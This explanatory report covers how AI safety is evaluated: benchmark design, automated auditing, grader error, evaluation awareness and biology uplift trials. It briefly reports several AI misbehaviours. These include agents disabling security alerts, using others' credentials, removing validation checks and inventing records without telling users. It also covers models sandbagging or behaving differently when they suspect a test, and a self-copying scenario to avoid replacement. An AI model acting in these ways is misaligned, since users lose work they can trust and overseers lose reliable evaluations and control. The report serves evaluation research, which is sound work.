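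Single-prompt tests also miss pressure that builds over a conversation. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's recommendations, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the intention. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 commercial models ranked differently under longer attacks than under single prompts. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but only some models did worse under the longer attacks, and others did better.

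To fix this, Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, so its failure rate rises with the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of 20-turn ones. Evaluators can therefore compare two models only over conversations of similar length.

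### Answer format

The answer format can change a behaviour score by more than most differences between models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) put the same questions to five leading models twice, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The last two rows of the table are controls, which measure correctness instead of safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change in points |
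|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On BBQ, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17% with multiple-choice questions to 0.8% with open questions. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 points to less than 2.5, so models that appeared to differ in bias on the multiple-choice questions looked nearly identical on the open ones.

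Open answers may score higher because they are graded more leniently. The controls are evidence against general leniency, which would have raised scores on those exam questions too. But the grader could still be lenient about bias in particular, since a vague paragraph can easily pass as unbiased, while exam questions have definite answers. Human grades on a sample of the open BBQ answers would be better evidence than the controls.

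It is also unclear which score is right. People seldom give a chatbot a list of stereotypes to choose from, so the open version is closer to ordinary conversation. But a model that sorts job applicants into fixed categories is doing something closer to multiple choice. The study recommends reporting both scores and the gap between them, which is good advice in either case.

The researcher found the format effect by accident, then ran a second experiment to confirm it, with 18 preregistered tests that could have refuted it. Fifteen passed fully and three passed partly. This design is stronger than that of most benchmark studies, but the confirmation came from the same researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the evaluation software and also ranked as the safest of the six models in the wider study. The main conclusions hold when Opus is excluded, though the researcher says the best check would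 be a replication using software built with a different model.

The accident involved a scaffold that splits a task into parts and sends each part to a separate copy of the model. Safety scores dropped by 7.3 points, apparently because of the scaffold, but the records showed that the copies received the answer options in at most 4% of cases. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. Removing the options lowered scores here but raised them in the table, presumably because the scaffold still had to produce one of the listed answers at the end.

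The same scaffold cut the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, so the average hardly changed. An evaluator therefore has to test the combination of model and scaffold that people will use.

Software can cause errors just as large. A bug in the program that extracted the chosen letter created a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced this to differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write.

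### Stated values and conduct

Some single-prompt tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or what would be right. TrustLLM, a widely cited suite, casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent would do. Using them as evidence assumes that a model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others.

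They illustrate the problem with an AI system at a company that plans to replace it with a version that has had more safety training. In three short paragraphs, a questionnaire tells the system about the replacement, mentions that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A working agent would find the same facts scattered among lunch plans, office gossip, a fire-safety policy and an email about the new version. It would have to realise that the email was about its own replacement and think of copying itself without a prompt. It would also have far more options than yes or no, since an agent with a keyboard and mouse can do most of what a remote worker can.

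The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report the prediction honestly. Before psychologists use a questionnaire to measure extraversion in people, they check that high scorers behave in a more extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want the same kind of evidence for models. They give good reasons why a model's answers and behaviour might differ, but concede that their case is preliminary and the question is still open. Researchers would have to measure both to find out how much they differ.

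Developers can reasonably reply that a cheap test can be useful even if it doesn't predict how a model will behave. If one version of a model passes 95% of a fixed test set and the next passes 80% with the same prompts, format and grader, something has changed that should be investigated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes building fixed tests from failures the company has already identified and running them on each new generation of models. The tests cover, among other things, whether agents bypass explicit denials, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

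OpenAI also compared one such test with behaviour in real use. The rates differed, but models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use. This result supports using fixed tests to compare models, although it comes from the developer and concerns a test of behaviour rather than a questionnaire. A falling score is a good reason to investigate, but a steady one shows only that the known failures have not returned.

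### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

A developer choosing a model for an agent may compare candidates on a single safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether four benchmarks were interchangeable for this purpose, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks when asked.

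R-Judge's headline number is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. It can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe records the model catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless records it wrongly calls unsafe. Harmless records that it judges correctly do not appear in the formula.

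R-Judge has 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. The table compares OpenAI's o3-mini with a rule that labels every record "unsafe". The counts for o3-mini are approximate because they come from its rounded published rates.

| | Always "unsafe" | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught | 301 | 167 |
| Unsafe records missed | 0 | 134 |
| Harmless records called unsafe | 270 | 8 |
| Harmless records recognised | 0 | 262 |
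| F1 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The rule never looks at a record, yet its F1 is almost as high as o3-mini's and higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly, shows that the rule can't tell them apart. Llama-3.1-8B did little better than the rule on this measure because it recognised only 4% of the safe records. But its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.7, level with o3-mini's.

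A rule that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. That is 0.95 for a set that is 90% unsafe and 0.18 for one that is 10% unsafe, so F1 scores from sets with different mixes are not comparable. A report that gives the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives lets readers calculate whichever measure suits their decision.

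Models also ranked very differently across the benchmarks. Of the 18 shared models, Llama-3.1-8B was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge but had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. AgentHarm scores an agent as safe on a harmful task if it refuses the task or fails at it, so a weak model can get a high safety score.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between how well a model recognised harmless behaviour and how well it did on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so comparing benchmarks on a handful of models can mislead. Leaving out one developer's models moved the 18-model figure to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39, so the data neither confirm nor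 exclude a modest link between judging conduct well and behaving well.

AgentHarm results did agree with those of one other test, a test of safety against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. After adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on the two tests, with a wide 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97 from resampling the developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is not evidence of safety in general. The correlation also covers only the 19 models that could complete AgentHarm's tool use. If the two missing models had each scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero. An evaluator could still use the jailbreak prompts, which need no tools, to help decide which models to run through AgentHarm first.

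### How automated auditing works

Fixed tests cover only the failures their builders thought of, and building realistic situations by hand is slow. Automated auditing uses language models to do much of this work. In one failure that OpenAI disclosed from its internal use, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An audit for similar failures could work as follows.

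1. Researchers define the behaviour to look for, in this case disabling a safeguard because of an ambiguous instruction, and write down what a good agent would do.
2. An auditor model invents a situation in which the behaviour could occur, including the task, the user's instructions and the files that the agent will find.
3. The tested model starts work. The auditor or another model plays the user and writes the output of each tool that the tested model calls.
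4. The auditor reads what happened and adapts the situation. If the agent left the alerts on, the auditor might make the instruction vaguer or have the alerts interrupt the task.
5. A grading model reads the whole transcript and scores it against a rubric.
6. People check the serious cases and a sample of the others, and turn confirmed failures into fixed tests.

OpenAI's auditor agents can change both the task and the environment between attempts. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and builds fixed tests from them, so a resource-intensive search can produce tests that are easy to run on every later model.

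This makes each extra situation much cheaper to write, but other costs remain. OpenAI gives its auditors a lot of computing power, and people still have to define the behaviour and check the results. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends bringing in specialists such as psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. Containment also costs money. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan.

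If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000, an evaluator needs to test about 3,000 random situations for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. An auditor that searches for weaknesses may find it in far fewer attempts. But the number of failures the auditor finds depends on how hard it searched, so that number can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter them.

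To estimate more closely how models behave in real use, OpenAI takes conversations from its service, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. When the task involves tools, a separate model simulates the tools' output from a snapshot of the files and a record of the original tool calls. The tasks are realistic and the comparison between models is fair, but the method is less suited to finding rare failures, and errors in the simulated output can still reveal to the tested model that the situation is artificial.

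### Errors in the grading model

Language models can grade far more transcripts than people can, but their mistakes are systematic. According to Business Standard, Anthropic identifies several, which can include overlooking harmful information, favouring longer responses and preferring models from the grader's own developer. A grader might pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow.

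Small error rates can distort a comparison when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. If it flags a share q of all transcripts, the estimated true share of bad ones is

(q − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04).

If the grader flags 5% of model A's transcripts and 6% of model B's, the estimated true rates of misbehaviour are 1.3% and 2.6%. B's estimated rate is twice A's, even though the raw scores are similar. But if the grader comes from A's developer and wrongly flags 5% of B's good transcripts instead of 4%, B's estimated rate is also 1.3%. Evaluators therefore need to compare the grader with human judgement separately for each model they test.

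A model's agreement with humans on one task is little evidence of how well it will agree with them on another. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging whether a research idea is promising is very different from checking whether an agent deleted a file, so evaluators can't use that figure to estimate an audit's error rate.

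Regrading with a second model is a simple but limited check. When Wang and colleagues did this for their jailbreak and blackmail tests, the scores correlated at 0.97 or higher. An alternative grader agreed less well on AgentHarm refusals, at 0.69. High agreement makes a random error unlikely, but two models with similar training may make the same mistake. Caban's warning about shared bias applies here too, since related models may also invent the situations and play the user. Using auditors from several developers, and cases that people write or collect from real incidents, would reduce this risk.

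### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may appear in the model's reasoning or only in its internal activity. It matters more for tests of tendency than for most tests of ability, because a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and badly in real use.

Anthropic has published rates for its recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes them from the system card released with Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice.

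| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that these rates do not show how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all audit transcripts but never in the 43% where it suspects a test. Its rate in the remaining transcripts is then about 1.8%, less than double the measured rate. That would be a tolerable error if suspicion were spread evenly. But situations that offer a chance of serious harm probably look the most like tests, so awareness could hide much more of the behaviour that evaluators care about most. Awareness that the investigator fails to detect would add to the error.

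Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models with high rates of what it calls metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models ignored warnings less often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests exaggerated the problem. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the effect of awareness depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that believes the test measures skill might treat a warning as an obstacle to overcome, while one that suspects the test measures obedience might follow the warning carefully.

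More realistic situations make models less likely to recognise a test, but only for a while. Models notice inconsistent tool output, made-up data and obstacles that look too convenient, and OpenAI finds that an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep making their environments more realistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also connects this awareness with sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

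Anthropic's November recommendations distinguish observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change altered its behaviour. The published awareness rates are observational. To measure how awareness of a test affects behaviour, an evaluator could run the same situations with and without signs of a test, assigned at random, and compare the rates of misbehaviour. A large difference would show that the model's behaviour depends on those signs. No difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

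How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on what share of misaligned models it would catch. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about developers' pre-release assessments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden tendency to misbehave, and that the audit never flags a good model. If the audit catches 95% of bad models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only half, a pass lowers it to about 5%. Nobody knows the catch rate for the most capable models, and reviewers have found signs that audits miss some misbehaviour. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that more had gone undetected.

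## Testing people with the model: biology from question sets to the laboratory

Audits and task tests examine what a model does, but in many biological threat models a person does the dangerous work and the model only gives advice. The risk then also depends on what that person can do with the advice. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that the model helps, which the evidence doesn't always support.

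### Designing an uplift trial

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design in detail, including the parts that went wrong.

The participants should resemble the actor in the threat model. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they may have learned faster than most beginners. Recruiting enough suitable people takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of a pre-release model in which more than 7,000 invitations and 2,000 registrations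 yielded 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The control group should have whatever people could use without the model, which normally means the internet. In Active Site's trial, both groups could search the web and watch videos, but only one could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models came without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because the trial was meant to measure ability, not safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which group they were in.

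Keeping AI away from a control group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers, that participants can use a chatbot at home, and that people who work in the same place may share what they learn. Each of these makes the measured difference between the groups smaller. Active Site blocked AI tools and messaging on the study's devices, put the groups in separate rooms and banned studying outside the sessions. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

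Random assignment ensures that only chance decides which group gets the more able people. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a program whose random numbers nobody could choose or later change. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them.

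The primary endpoint is the main outcome, which researchers name in advance so that they can't later pick the most striking of many results. Active Site set five tasks, and its primary endpoint was completing the three central to producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making the virus itself. A strict endpoint like this is close to the actual harm, but few people reach it, so the researchers also recorded milestones and smaller steps. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the pass mark for making the virus because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic.

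To keep the trial from creating the danger it studied, participants worked with harmless materials on separate tasks whose products did not combine into anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and outside advisers on biosecurity and national security authorised publication. Because of these safety limits, the trial is also a proxy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, but they could not ask anyone for help or study at home. The laboratory made success easier and the restrictions made it harder, so the completion rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what novices could do elsewhere.

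The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with the model, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 8.57 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a benefit that does not exist and a 90% chance of detecting the expected benefit if it is real (the trial's statistical power). Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, based on pilot simulations. With these rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to their own figure of about 75.

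The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, estimates that it cost $1.9 million and says a team of four spent more than a year on it. METR also estimates that the virology test described below cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. So a question set can cost more to build than a laboratory trial costs to run, though it is much cheaper to repeat on the next model.

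### Virology questions

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge of how to fix failed experiments. The non-profit SecureBio developed it with virologists and left out explicitly hazardous material. The VCT is closer to practical work than WMDP, which mostly tests textbook and research knowledge.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question 0.1% of the time. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

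In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions from their own specialities, according to METR. Models available in 2026 scored 55% to 61%, which the Hindustan Times describes as level with teams of the best virologists.

Comparing VCT scores from different reports takes some care. Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts 279. The developer left out the 172 questions that include images, ran only the other 107, and warns against treating the result as a score on the full test.

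The VCT also leaves out part of the work a novice would have to do. For each question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner may not recognise that an experiment has failed.

### Novices at a computer

Computer-based trials test novices, but not their laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, run with researchers from SecureBio and the American firm Scale AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet, so that each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer coding problems. Most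 did one task, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% when they also had models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% and 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time. But the extra time cannot explain much of the novices' lead, because novices without models had it too and scored well below the experts.

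Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are ratios of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5, which is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1. The findings call for caution mainly because the written results come from only ten people, some participants had experience testing language models, and everyone knew when they had a model.

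Models did not help novices on one of the eight problem sets, a long exercise in virology design. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The study had given every participant the research paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, much of the help that models give novices on such tasks comes from finding published knowledge faster. A section of the instructions was also missing by accident, so this result is less reliable than the others.

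Models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On molecular biology questions, models alone reached 49% and novices with models 25%. The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

### Novices in the laboratory

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives this and some other results as ratios, where a number above 1 means the group with models did better.

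| Outcome | Ratio of success rates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone (68.8% against 55.3%) | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders (79.7% against 62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all tasks together | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all tasks together | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

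The result for regular attenders deserves less weight than its P value alone would justify, even though it looks like the strongest evidence of a benefit. It excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that at least one result is significant by luck.

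The last two rows come from an analysis the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished. It allows for differences in people's skill and uses results from all five tasks to inform the estimate for each one. It gives an 85.5% probability that models help on a typical task. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

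### What the interval allows

"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with the models having made no difference. The data are also compatible with many other effects, and the interval gives their range. Newspaper readers could easily misread the phrase as saying that the models made no difference.

For the core sequence, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With the control group's success rate of 6.6%, that means a rate between about 1.6% and 17% with models. The models may therefore have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the relative benefit it was designed to detect.

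The cause was the low completion rate. The sample-size formula shows how many more people the trial would have needed.

| Assumption about the core sequence | Success without and with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' plan | 18.8% and 40.4% | 72 |
| Forecasts made before the results | 12.0% and 27.0% | 115 |
| Observed control rate, models double the odds | 6.6% and 12.4% | about 440 |
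| Observed control rate, models raise success 1.42-fold | 6.6% and 9.4% | about 1,600 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rate observed in the control group, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial shows fairly well whether many novices could finish the work with a 2025 chatbot, but not how much the chatbot improves their odds. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the success rate of novices with models runs from about 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high for these models and conditions. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. METR reports that the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that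 several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

Researchers could respond to this problem by running a larger trial or choosing a less strict endpoint. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with volunteers, rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. It argues that researchers should record in detail how the model changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The later study of transcripts from Active Site's trial shows that detailed records can be useful. But a developer deciding on safeguards may need to know whether success has risen from 5% to 15%, and a description of ten people cannot show that.

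### Why the results differ

Manual skill is the obvious explanation for the gap between the VCT and laboratory results. A written answer can't teach somebody to keep a sample sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

Yet the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, but more than half of the control group managed it, and models helped most clearly on this task. Assembling DNA includes a planning stage done entirely at a computer, where models should be strong, but participants struggled with it.

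In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 people in the group succeeded, 21% of the 56, which suggested that manual work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right materials and the right method. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, about twice the success rate that the original analysis implied for the manual stage.

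The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, at least 31 of the 60 people who requested any materials had a plan that could not have worked, and the models had frequently given wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced plausible wrong answers quickly. Novices may be less likely than experts to notice such a mistake and ask again, because they have little to check the answer against.

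Novices also failed to get the information the models could provide. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although most questions in the 279-question version of the VCT depend on images and a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap, with models alone outscoring novices who had access to models. Using models more isn't a simple remedy, because the participants in Active Site's trial who used them most did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models increasingly believed that models would have helped.

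The two trials also defined success differently. Many written tasks are multiple choice, and one person can attempt dozens of them. The core laboratory sequence gave each participant a single result after eight weeks, and failing any one task made that result a failure. Small improvements at individual steps can therefore show up clearly in a computer trial but hardly at all in the final laboratory result.

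### Overstated danger or outdated models

One reading of the evidence is that question sets overstate the danger. o3 outscored nearly all the specialists on the VCT, but people with access to o3 and other models completed the core sequence no more often than the control group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that, besides doing the laboratory work, an attacker would have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it, and that it is hard to test the risk across all these steps.

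The other reading is that the laboratory trial tested models that are now largely outdated. It began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and its results appeared in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse on badly written prompts. Both faults hurt novices in particular. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

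If manual skill was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial with better models should show them helping only a little more than the old ones did. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the number of people who get through the planning stage should rise sharply, and so should the number who finish. The transcripts give some support to the second prediction, but replayed conversations test only the model's advice, not how a person would do with it at the bench. Both explanations are probably partly right, since 17 of the 29 participants whose plan could have worked still failed.

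No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, on the grounds that existing tests use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than earlier question sets, but they still do not involve novices.

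Developers also run their own uplift trials, mostly on planning tasks done at a computer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Such trials are quick enough to influence a release, but they usually test a single model, and earlier ones had as few as eight to ten participants.

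A laboratory trial can hardly be finished before a model is released. METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Active Site gave participants access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. This kept the trial more current, but the result describes a changing mixture of models and can't show how well any one of them would have done.

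METR proposes running large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the question sets that developers run on every release. Most of the cost is fixed, so one trial could cover several models. But a developer would sometimes release a model months before a trial showed it to be dangerous. METR accepts this only where the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers cannot tighten the safeguards on open-weight models after release, because anyone can download and modify them. RAND found that removing these models' safeguards was cheap and easy, and a developer cannot recall the copies.

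Even an up-to-date repeat would cover only novices. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential for some of the most serious threats, such as the design of new weapons, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and the research needs closer oversight. Success is also harder to define, because there is no established protocol to judge a new design against.

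## Checking whether a cheap test predicts a costly one

People noticed the gap between virology scores and laboratory results because somebody had run both kinds of test. Evaluators should make the same comparison on purpose, with many models, before they base any decision on a cheap test's scores.

### The procedure

1. Choose models from several developers, with as many as possible near the danger level, the costly score at which the decision would change.
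2. Run both tests on every model. Keep the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts on the costly test the same throughout.
3. Fit a simple relation between the two scores, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve.
4. Leave some models out, fit the relation again, and predict their costly scores from their cheap ones. Repeat until every model has a prediction that its own result did not influence.
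5. Report the errors for models near the danger level separately from the average error.

Evaluators usually leave out one model at a time when they check the prediction. This is a lenient check if a close relative of that model stays in the set. Leaving out all of one developer's models, or the whole newest generation, more closely matches predicting results for a new model. If evaluators used the models' results to choose questions for the cheap test, they have to redo that choice each time using only the remaining models.

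The fifth step matters because the average error can be small even when predictions are poor for the models near the danger level. Suppose the danger level is a score of 50% on the costly test, and predictions are off by 4 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5 points. A model predicted to score 45% then has a 16% chance of scoring above 50%, while a model predicted to score 20% has almost no chance. But on a hard task, most weak models score near zero, which is easy to predict. If 15 of 20 models score near zero, the average error will look small even when the cheap test doesn't predict the scores of the other five.

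Noise in the costly test limits how accurately a cheap test can predict its results. With only ten attempts per model, as on "The Last Ones", even a cheap test that perfectly predicted a model's true average score would often miss the observed one. The problem is worse for uplift trials, because there are too few of them to fit any relationship between cheap test scores and trial results.

### General ability and stronger models

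Even unrelated tests can easily show a high correlation across models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. This is also why so many safety benchmarks track general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks to measure the overall speed of AI progress, which makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks have a lot in common.

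The partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for general ability:

r(c,t | g) = [r(c,t) − r(c,g) × r(t,g)] / √{[1 − r(c,g)²] × [1 − r(t,g)²]},

where c is the cheap test, t the costly one and g a measure of general ability. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with general ability at 0.90. The numerator is then 0.80 − 0.81, and the partial correlation is about −0.05. Among models of equal general ability, the cheap score would tell an evaluator nothing about the costly one.

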